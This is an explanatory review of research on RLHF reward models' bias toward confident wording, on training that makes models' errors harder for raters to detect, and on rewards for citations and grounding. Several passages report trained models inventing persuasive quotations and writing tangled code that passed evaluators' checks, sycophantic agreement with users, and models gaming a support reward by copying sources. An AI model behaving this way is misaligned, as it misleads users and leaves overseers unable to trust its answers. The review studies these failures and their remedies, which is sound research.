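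|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 56% | 22% |
| 40% | Hedging never pays | 83% | 33% |
| 70% | Hedging never pays | Hedging never pays | 67% |

Some preference for confident answers is justified. If raters caught every error, a confident answer's average approval would equal p, its probability of being right, so an answer that is 70% likely to be right should beat a hedge worth 0.5. The preference becomes a problem when raters miss errors. If they catch fewer than half, even a confident answer that is certain to be wrong scores higher than the hedge.

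The policy can raise its expected approval by being right more often or by making its errors harder to catch. Suppose p is the probability that an answer is correct and d is the probability that the rater catches an error. With p at 0.4 and d at 0.5, approval is 0.70. Raising p to 0.5 increases approval to 0.75, while lowering d to 0.4 increases it to 0.76. Hiding errors raises approval more than an equal improvement in accuracy whenever 1 − p is greater than d, as happens on hard questions with weak checking.

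Real raters also reject some correct answers, and most reward models learn from comparisons between answers rather than approvals of single answers. Neither changes the basic incentive, because an error that raters miss still receives as much reward as a correct answer.

### What raters miss and what they dislike

Wording strongly affects d. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions. Some prompts told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and others told them to be cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The figures exclude refusals.

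| Instruction to the model | Errors found by crowd workers | Errors found by the researchers | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |

The crowd workers ranked the three styles in exactly the wrong order. The last column is a rough estimate of d, and probably too high, because some of the answers the workers marked may have been correct. The researchers' judgments may also have been biased towards their own hypothesis, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Based on the study's pay rates, a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for a list of faults.

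Errors that raters do catch may not lower an answer's score much either. Another group of workers in Hosking and colleagues' study gave answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), though this may be because better answers seemed more assertive.

Raters' mild dislike of hedging shows up in the public datasets that developers use to train reward models. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four of these datasets for expressions of doubt, such as "I think it's", and of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's". Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so the raters showed no preference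 for them.

However, a plain statement is enough to sound confident. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people which answers about obscure capital cities they would rely on. Nearly 90% relied on a plain "The answer is…", about as many as relied on an expression of certainty, while about 90% chose to look the answer up if it began with a hedge. A model therefore gains the approval that goes with confidence just by dropping its hedges.

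### From raters to reward models

Zhou and colleagues then tested an open reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on these datasets. They asked for a country's capital and used the model to score 30 common phrasings for the start of an answer. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

The score gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording corresponds, under the formula that converts gaps to probabilities, to a 99.7% chance that a rater prefers the plain wording. Yet raters had chosen hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones in the training data. The reward model seems to have turned a mild preference into a nearly absolute one. The comparison is loose because the model scored opening phrases with no capital city after them, which is unusual input, while the raters had compared complete texts that differed in many other ways.

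Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of stated confidence more directly in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They made two copies of each answer they took from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, then added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and a score from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models they tested consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the answer was labelled the worse of its pair in the benchmark. The copies were otherwise identical, so only the stated confidence can explain the preference.

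Newer reward models still have the bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that did well on RewardBench 2's factuality questions. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and left others direct. A reward model that knows the subject should rank the answers in this order:

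correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, which broke the last part of this order. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained against them would often get a higher reward for a confident wrong answer than for a hedged correct one.

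Reward models also show sycophancy, a related bias towards answers that agree with the user's views. Fein and colleagues chose questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the user's error at rates ranging from 24%, for the best Skywork model, to 63%, for OpenAssistant's. A model trained by the Allen Institute for AI did so 58% of the time. When the user's suggestion was right, the four newer models agreed with it 84% to nearly 100% of the time. Fein and colleagues found no simple edit that reduced the harmful agreement without also affecting the useful agreement or causing other damage. This bias is harder to remove than a bias against hedging because agreement is evidence of quality when users are right.

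### What happens to the trained models

Language models trained with RLHF tend to hedge less. In the GPT-3 family, Zhou and colleagues found that the base and instruction-tuned models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, used more expressions of certainty. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way, but the chat models had both instruction tuning and RLHF, so the difference can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

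Leng and colleagues compared two instruction-tuned models with versions further trained on preferences, one with PPO and the other with DPO. They asked each model to answer common-sense questions and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The instruction-tuned models' ratings varied fairly widely, while the preference-trained versions gave mostly high ratings.

A model can become more confident without becoming worse calibrated if its accuracy also rises. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. With Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell in nine of twelve tests and rose in three. On common-sense questions, for instance, it fell from 20.8 to 17.3 points while accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. With Mistral 7B, calibration error changed only slightly, rising more often than it fell.

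The Llama model was already overconfident before any reinforcement learning. When it had to answer a set of school mathematics problems without writing out any working, it got only 12.2% right and had a calibration error of 86 points, so its stated confidence must have averaged about 98%.

A model's token probabilities can lose calibration separately from the confidence it expresses in words. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described such a loss after this stage of training, and Leng and colleagues point to sharpened probabilities as a possible cause. The formula for the ideal policy shows how sharpening works. Suppose the starting model gives two answers well-calibrated probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the reward model scores the first answer just 0.05 higher and β is 0.02, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of that answer by e²·⁵, or about 12. This raises its probability to 95%, even though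 the model has learned nothing new about which answer is true.

RLHF can also increase vagueness if raters accept it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on a test called Marketplace. After training, more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction rating, up 48% from before. Unverified claims, empty rhetoric, true but misleading statements, and weasel words (vague qualifiers that commit the writer to nothing) all became more common. InstructGPT similarly learned to hedge needlessly because its raters rewarded hedging. Confident wording can win raters' approval in the same way.

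### Training that makes errors harder to catch

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence that RLHF can lower d. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known right answers, and paid people to judge the models' outputs.

The first task used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. A tuned Llama 2 7B chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A tuned DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote the programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test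 cases.

Each evaluator saw a given question only once and did not know which model had answered it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements. The study took 150 hours of evaluation.

Wen and colleagues used three training rewards. For the reading task, one reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated how evaluators tested programs. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with an evaluator's verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63) and higher than that between true correctness and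 an evaluator's verdicts (0.49).

The table shows how the evaluators' judgements changed. The column on wrong answers covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
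| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

The models barely improved at either task, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. In the formula, p stayed about the same while d fell from 0.59 to 0.35, from 0.53 to 0.30 and from 0.70 to 0.52. In the first case, the evaluators ended up worse than chance at choosing between two answers.

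Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on programs from the RLHF model (558 seconds against 540), so laziness does not explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, which is too many for the result to come from a few gullible people. With only ten evaluators, the programming result is the weakest statistically (p = 0.049).

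RLHF made the models' errors harder to see in several ways. On the reading task, both versions made up evidence, but the RLHF version's was more convincing. In one case, it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with an invented quotation full of economic figures, and the evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics". It also argued for only one answer, whereas the earlier model sometimes argued for both in turn. The RLHF version's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, and its clearer structure let the evaluator find the mistake.

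The reading test may have pushed the model towards persuasion more than ordinary use would. Llama 2 can process only about 4,000 tokens at a time, less than the average passage, and Wen and colleagues' appendix lists the model's input as the question and answer options, with no mention of the passage. If the model did not have the full text, it had few ways to improve its accuracy. The programming reward was also much weaker than the full set of tests available to Wen and colleagues. Both models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had limited time. The percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for current assistants, but the mechanism requires only a policy that can learn and a reward that misses the same errors as people do.

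A detector that Wen and colleagues trained on internal activations did little better than chance on their own RLHF model. The same method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Remedies before and during reward training

One approach is to help raters catch more errors. Giving them more time may not be enough. Wen and colleagues based their task-specific reward on judgements from people with no time limit, but training on it still led hurried evaluators to accept a share of wrong answers that was 24 percentage points higher. AI models can also assist raters by criticising an answer, breaking the task into steps, writing tests or debating each other. Wen and colleagues note that few studies of such help had measured how well it works on subtle, misleading errors. In the earlier illustration, a hedge with a reward of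 0.5 beats a guess that is 40% likely to be right only if raters catch more than 83% of errors. Wen and colleagues' evaluators caught between 53% and 70% even before RLHF made errors harder to catch.

Clearer labelling rules could change how raters treat the errors and hedges they notice. Hosking and colleagues propose using trained and well-paid raters, or several raters per answer, and Zhou and colleagues propose teaching raters about the bias against hedging. Neither team tested its proposal. A rule that always favoured hedging would make models hedge too much. If every hedged answer received a reward of 0.8, even perfect raters would push the model to hedge whenever it was less than 80% sure. The reward for a hedge has to depend on whether the confident answer would have been wrong, which is the idea behind rewards that score stated uncertainty.

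Leng and colleagues changed the reward model instead. They gave each answer in a set of comparisons a high and a low confidence score, then trained the reward model to prefer the high score on the better answer of each pair and the low score on the worse one. In a second method, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score during reinforcement learning:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

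Here r is the score for the answer without its confidence statement. When the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores one point above the recent average gains 0.8, and one that scores one point below it loses 0.8. The table gives calibration error, in points, for Llama 3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Training | SciQ (science) | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
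| Instruction tuning only | 9.3 | 20.8 | 46.1 |
| Ordinary PPO | 6.8 | 17.3 | 42.5 |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 9.6 | 22.2 | 54.8 |
| Same prompts, calibrated reward model | 2.7 | 12.1 | 39.9 |
| Some prompts asking for confidence, adjusted reward | 3.2 | 4.6 | 34.9 |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative because they use the same prompts and differ only in the reward model. Replacing the reward model cut calibration error by 7 to 15 points on these tests. Accuracy changed by less than a point on the first two tests and rose by about three points on TruthfulQA. Scores on two tests of general chat ability stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

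Lower calibration error did not always make the stated confidence more useful. On TruthfulQA, the model trained with the adjusted reward was no more likely to state higher confidence for a right answer than for a wrong one. It had mostly learned to state lower confidence for all answers. Both methods also treat a preferred or high-scoring answer as if it were correct. If raters preferred a confident error, the calibrated reward model learns to reward high confidence in that error.

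Fein and colleagues edited five reward models without retraining them. They averaged each model's internal activations separately over hedged and direct answers, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging, and removed the component along that direction before the model computed its score. All five then penalised hedging less. They still scored direct answers above hedged ones when they could pick the right answer, but now scored hedged answers higher when they couldn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

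A similar edit for stated confidence (low, medium or high) worked less consistently. It raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, whose preferences about confidence were already informative. A half-strength edit left the second model's correlation roughly unchanged. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model against the edited reward models, so it is unknown whether these gains carry over to the finished assistant.

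A fix for one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B against the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward, a common remedy for long-winded answers. They used GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The table compares runs without the penalty to runs with the largest penalty, averaged over four repeats.

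| | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for short facts | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have considered the length penalty a success. The penalty may work partly by discouraging hedges, since at its largest it took 0.08 points off the reward for every token, or 0.8 points for a ten-token hedge.

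Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a real fix from one that has moved the problem elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The same edited reward model can help one policy and harm another, because the two policies write different answers when they train against it. To test a fix, developers therefore have to optimise a policy against the edited reward, at least briefly or with best-of-n sampling, and measure how its answers change. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias cleanly.

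### Is reinforcement learning itself at fault?

In the clearest test, Wen and colleagues kept the algorithm but retrained their models with accurate rewards, given only for the right answer on the reading task and only for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, while evaluators' approval rose slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted increased far less than it had under the original rewards. On the programming task, evaluators also became better calibrated. On the reading task, part of the effect came from weak arguments, because the accurate reward did not depend on the explanation and many evaluators said they were unsure.

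When Leng and colleagues used a calibrated reward model with the same algorithm and prompts, the trained model's stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Their DPO model became more confident than its instruction-tuned predecessor without any reinforcement learning, so a model can learn the bias directly from preference comparisons. In Lamparth and colleagues' runs without a length penalty, RLHF against a current reward model did not change stated confidence or factual accuracy. However, Meta had already tuned their starting model, which may have picked up most of its confidence then.

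This evidence counts against the strongest version of the charge, which is that RLHF makes models structurally indifferent to truth. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical paper with no experiments of its own, argues this on the grounds that the reward measures satisfaction and "truth carries no gradient". In the approval formula, however, a small increase in p raises approval by d times that increase. Truth therefore does carry a gradient, in proportion to how often raters catch errors, and the gradient is zero only if they catch none. The paper's argument about wording is better supported. A model whose internal probabilities are well calibrated can still mislead people if it states everything as plain fact, and the reward models that researchers have tested mostly encourage this.

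Reinforcement learning can add to the problem through over-optimisation. The model learns to exploit weaknesses in the raters' judgement that its original answers did not, as with the unreadable programs that passed every simple test. Reinforcement learning also sharpens token probabilities, even when the reward is perfectly accurate. If a model gives one answer a 60% chance of being correct and another 40%, it maximises its expected reward by always giving the first, so training pushes that answer's probability towards 100%. An accurate reward for correctness removes the incentive to mislead raters, but it does not by itself teach the model to report that it was only 60% sure.

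## Training models to give sources that a reader can check

Raters approve many false answers because they don't have time to research them. A developer can reduce that work by training the model to attach passages from its sources to its answers. The rater then only has to judge whether a passage supports a claim, which usually takes little more than careful reading. If raters catch more errors this way, their comparisons reflect accuracy better, and the model earns less reward for confident guesses. Users of the finished model can check its answers the same way.

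### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from the Reddit forum ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"). At each step, the model received a summary of its situation, including the question and the visible part of the current page, and issued a command.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
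| Click on a link | Opens a page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where a phrase occurs |
| Quote | Saves an extract from the current page as a reference |
| Scroll, top, back | Moves around the page or returns to the last one |
| End | Stops browsing, either to write an answer or to skip a nonsensical or controversial question |

The summary was the model's only record of earlier steps. When it stopped browsing, it received the question and its saved extracts, and wrote an answer that cited the extracts by number.

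GPT-3 could not use the browser without training, because it had never seen the commands. OpenAI therefore collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser. It also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model answers, each with its own references. The instructions asked for relevant, coherent answers with support from trustworthy sources. OpenAI used these data in four ways:

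1. It trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations, including the browsing commands.
2. It trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation. The reward model read the references as well as the answer.
3. It trained the imitation model further with PPO against the reward model, with a KL penalty.
4. It used best-of-n sampling, with 4, 16 or 64 answers per question.

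Labelers preferred the largest reinforcement learning model to the imitation model 58% of the time. Best-of-64 sampling did better, at 68%, and combining the two added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites, and the reward model can then pick the attempt that found the best material. The reward model had also been trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-n models, which may have made it easier for reinforcement learning to exploit.

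Labelers preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Imitation alone should not raise that figure far above 50%, so the model probably learned something from the comparisons that it did not learn from the demonstrations. A second group of labelers preferred WebGPT's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. OpenAI had removed the references for this test, so visible citations can't explain that result.

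On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. Both figures were higher than GPT-3's and lower than people's. Nakano and colleagues did not directly measure whether WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3, because labelers found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. Most of the errors they did see were mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources. References make checking easier, but a rater still has to read them closely.

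### GopherCite's exact quotes

DeepMind's GopherCite attached a single quotation to each answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues built it from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). The system sent the user's question to Google Search unchanged and gave the model long excerpts from the pages returned.

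The model wrote its claim, the source's title and a quotation as a single line of text, with a different kind of bracket around each part. Once the model opened the bracket for the quotation, the software allowed only tokens that continued an exact passage from the source. The model could therefore not invent a quotation, though it could still choose a bad one. This constraint rules out fabrications like the economic figures that convinced an evaluator in Wen and colleagues' reading test.

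DeepMind did not ask people to write demonstrations. It showed Gopher a few examples, had it generate tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and asked raters to judge each answer on two points:

- **Plausible:** the answer is a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question.
- **Supported:** the quotation is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true.

An answer can be supported by its quoted source without being plausible, and vice versa. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing that claim. Raters marked this supported but not plausible, because it does not explain anything. When asked for the date on which the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, it gave a date but quoted lines of the poem that don't contain one, so the answer was plausible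 but not supported.

DeepMind tuned Gopher on about 5,000 answers rated both plausible and supported. It then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer raters preferred and whether an answer met both criteria. The reward model was given only what a user would see, which was the claim and the quotation without the rest of the page. It therefore could not detect a quotation taken out of context.

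The table shows how often raters judged answers both plausible and supported.

| Method | Short factual questions | ELI5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Instruction tuning, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Human answers and evidence | 83.5% | Not available |

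Reinforcement learning raised quality by about 10 points when the model gave one answer. Choosing the best of 64 answers raised the instruction-tuned model's scores by 20 to 30 points. This selection helped the reinforcement learning model less on short questions, perhaps because that model's answers had become more alike, which left less to choose from. The tests had only 115 and 121 questions, with margins of error of around 7 points, so the 5-point gap between the two models' best-of-64 results on short questions may be due to chance.

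### Declining the answers with low scores

GopherCite can also use the reward model to decline questions. It replies "I don't know" when the chosen answer's reward score falls below a threshold set by the developer. With a threshold that let it attempt about 70% of the questions, the share of attempted answers judged good rose from 80% to 90% on short questions and from 67% to 80% on ELI5. The table converts these rates into counts per 100 questions.

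| | Good answers | Bad answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions, no threshold | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Short questions, with threshold | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| ELI5, no threshold | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5, with threshold | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On short questions, the system gives up 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. This trade-off is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. On ELI5, the system gives up 11 good answers to avoid 19 bad ones, which is a better ratio. A developer can move the threshold at any time without retraining the model.

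Menick and colleagues also tried applying the threshold to the language model's own probability for its answer, but the reward score worked better. The reward score predicts whether raters will find an answer plausible and its quotation convincing, so a false answer with a convincing quotation can still score well above the threshold.

### Supported but false

Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers on TruthfulQA plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were true. At least 36.9% were therefore judged plausible and supported without being true. The original Gopher, which offered no evidence, gave true answers 31.0% of the time, partly because it more often gave uninformative replies.

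When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. GopherCite also answered that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, and quoted a passage about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

Requiring a quotation encourages false answers when few sources state the truth. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that answers truthfully has little to quote. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because articles debunk the myth that they use only 10%. Some true statements can't be supported by a short quotation. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", a model would have to list every president's occupations.

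TruthfulQA contains an unusual number of questions like these, and the raters' comments showed that they knew the claims were not literally true. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the errors. WebGPT, whose labelers had instructions to prefer trustworthy sources, did much better on the same test. But the two systems also differed in their models, search methods and graders, so the instructions may not explain the better result.

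Source quality is a separate problem. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned, without assessing their reliability. WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages, and when asked whether making a wish brings success, it replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". A list of approved sources would help only partly, because even good reference works contain errors and no list covers every subject.

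A quotation can also be accurate, come from a good source and still mislead. A model might cite a study and leave out several others that failed to replicate it. A rater who sees only the first study has no reason to object, so training rewards the model for choosing convincing quotations rather than representative ones. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. Both teams suggest debate, in which a second model searches for evidence against the claim, but neither tested it. Until such a method works, citations may make wrong answers more persuasive by making them look authoritative.

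### Rewards for evidence in 2025 and 2026

WebGPT and GopherCite depended on people to judge evidence. Newer projects mostly use language models or smaller checking models instead, which can score every answer during reinforcement learning. Many of these projects train search agents, models that run many searches and open pages before they answer.

A common method rewards the agent only for a correct final answer. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) found that this encourages shortcuts. Their training questions combine several facts, such as "Which painter studied under the designer of this bridge?" An agent can guess the painter from one clue without identifying the designer.

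To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues had a language model split each question into its separate facts. A fact counts only if the final response names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and other supported facts link it to the answer. The reward is then

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × evidence score

where "correct" is 1 or 0, and the evidence score is the share of facts that count, divided by the highest share among the agent's attempts at the question. The table shows the effect on an agent with 30 billion parameters. The first three columns of figures come from questions that split into 10.1 facts on average. The last is accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, with room for 128,000 tokens.

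| Training | Pages cited | Facts supported | Facts linked to the answer | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 20.5% |
| Reward for the answer only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 18.9% |
| Reward for answer and evidence | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 24.8% |

Rewarding only the answer made the agent cite fewer pages and support fewer facts. But it raised accuracy from 12.2% to 16.0% at the shorter length used in training, so a developer who tested only at that length would have missed the damage.

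In a smaller agent, giving the evidence reward to wrong answers as well as correct ones cut BrowseComp accuracy from 17.5% to 13.3%. Dropping the requirement that facts link to the answer cut accuracy from 17.5% to 15.1%, because the agent learned to collect names that fitted individual facts but had nothing to do with its answer. Zhang and colleagues also counted no more than 20 cited pages, so that the agent could not raise its score by citing everything it found.

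Short answers are easy to mark as correct, but research reports are not. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write long reports with citations. They first tuned it on about 16,000 examples, mostly from GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning with rubrics based on search results. In the early part of this training, they added a citation reward:

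citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that point to a real search result

A language model rates whether the cited text supports each claim (1, 0.5 or 0) and whether the text is relevant (1 or 0). The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings. A claim without a citation scores 0 if it needs one and 1 if it doesn't.

Suppose a report makes three claims. The source fully supports the first, which scores 1, and partly supports the second, which scores 0.67. The third needs a citation but has none, so it scores 0. The average is 0.56, and if both citations point to real search results, the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4, or 0.73. A report whose citations are all real but irrelevant would still earn 0.4, so this reward is better at preventing invented references than misused ones.

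Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision by 25.2 points and its citation recall by 20.0 on questions about scientific literature. The citation reward may have contributed little to these gains. When Shao and colleagues split a training run into two branches and switched off the citation reward in one, both performed about equally well overall. *MCite-RL* (2026), which trained models to cite images as well as text, found a clearer benefit from rewarding citations. Without a citation reward, citation precision rose slightly and then levelled off. DR Tulu's rubrics could already penalise poor use of sources, which may explain the difference.

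Other projects train narrower skills. *FineRef* (2026) teaches a model to draft an answer, find its own citation errors and correct them. *ATTRICITE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a scientist cited in a given passage. The training treats the scientist's choice as the right answer, although other papers might support the passage equally well.

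### Grounding in medicine and law

In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to diagnose heart conditions from hospital records and to answer bar exam questions. Each answer included the model's reasoning. A checking model compared this reasoning with one part of the evidence at a time, such as a scan report, and estimated the probability that the evidence supported it and the probability that it contradicted it. The grounding score is the first minus the second, taken from whichever part gave the strongest result in either direction. After rescaling it to run from 0 to 1, they used

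reward = valid format + correctness + 2 × grounding

The table shows the results for one model in each field. The last three rows give shares of all answers.

| | Heart conditions, Llama 3.2 3B, before and after | Law, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1 score for heart conditions) | 37.0% to 54.5% | 57.3% to 60.7% |
| Correct, and the evidence supports the reasoning | 31.8% to 61.6% | 18.8% to 41.0% |
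| Correct, but the evidence contradicts the reasoning | 6.2% to 3.4% | 12.8% to 4.3% |
| Wrong, and the evidence contradicts the reasoning | 11.6% to 2.4% | 10.3% to 6.0% |

The legal test was small, and its 3-point gain in accuracy is well within the margin of error. The change in how often evidence supported a correct answer is much larger.

These figures come from the same checking model that supplied the reward, so some of the gain may come from learning what that checker accepts. On heart conditions, correct and supported answers rose by 5 to 30 points across five models when measured with that checker, and by 1 to 16 points when measured with an independent one. Tamo and colleagues suggest that the independent checker was less sensitive because it had no medical training, but the smaller figures are the safer estimate.

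A reward for correctness alone raised the small Llama model's average grounding score from 45.3 to 56.4, on a scale from −100 to 100. Adding the grounding reward raised it to 77.0 but lowered the F1 score from 57.5% to 54.5%. Instruction tuning on example diagnoses did much worse. In Gemma 3 27B, it cut the average grounding score from 37.1 to 1.2 and the F1 score from 52.2% to 36.6%. The tuned model mentioned evidence in its reasoning, but the evidence rarely supported that reasoning.

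### Copying as a way to score well

The easiest way to write a sentence that a source supports is to copy it from the source. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show that reinforcement learning finds this shortcut quickly. They studied a common reward, the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support:

reward = own + c × (copied − own)

Here c is the share of sentences the model copied, "own" is the share of its own sentences that the passages support, and "copied" is the share of copied sentences that they support. In one human-labelled dataset, the passages failed to support 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves and 1.9% of those they copied. At those rates, raising c from 20% to 80% raises the reward from 89.9% to 96.0%, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

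Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and tried two standard defences. The table gives results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers. The last column shows the share of expected short answers that appeared in the text.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Questions declined | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
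| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| Support reward with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Support reward with copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the support reward alone, the model got a nearly perfect score for supported sentences by copying and writing very little. The KL penalty stopped the extra copying, but the model declined more questions. With the copying penalty, it declined most questions.

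GRPO, the training algorithm, is part of the problem because it scores whole answers. If an answer scores well, GRPO reinforces every sentence in it, including copied and empty ones. Pham and colleagues' alternative scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model copied less than half of it, it says something the question doesn't, and the passages support it. Training then compares each sentence with every other sentence in the eight answers the model wrote for that question.

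Across four models and five sets of questions, this method cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. In human checks of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. Two language models judged the answers about as useful as the original model's.

However, the trained models declined fewer of the questions that the passages could not answer. *GRACE* (2026) addresses that problem by training models to abstain and rewarding them for correct answers and for picking out the right evidence. The copying test also matches only words, so it counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing.

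Copying is useful when a reader wants exact words. Quote-Tuning, a 2024 method, encourages a model to quote from its pretraining data when it answers without documents to consult. The method samples several answers, measures how much of each matches trusted text from that data, and uses DPO to favour those that quote more. A program can then check the quotations against the trusted text. A match shows that the words are genuine, but not that they are true or answer the question.

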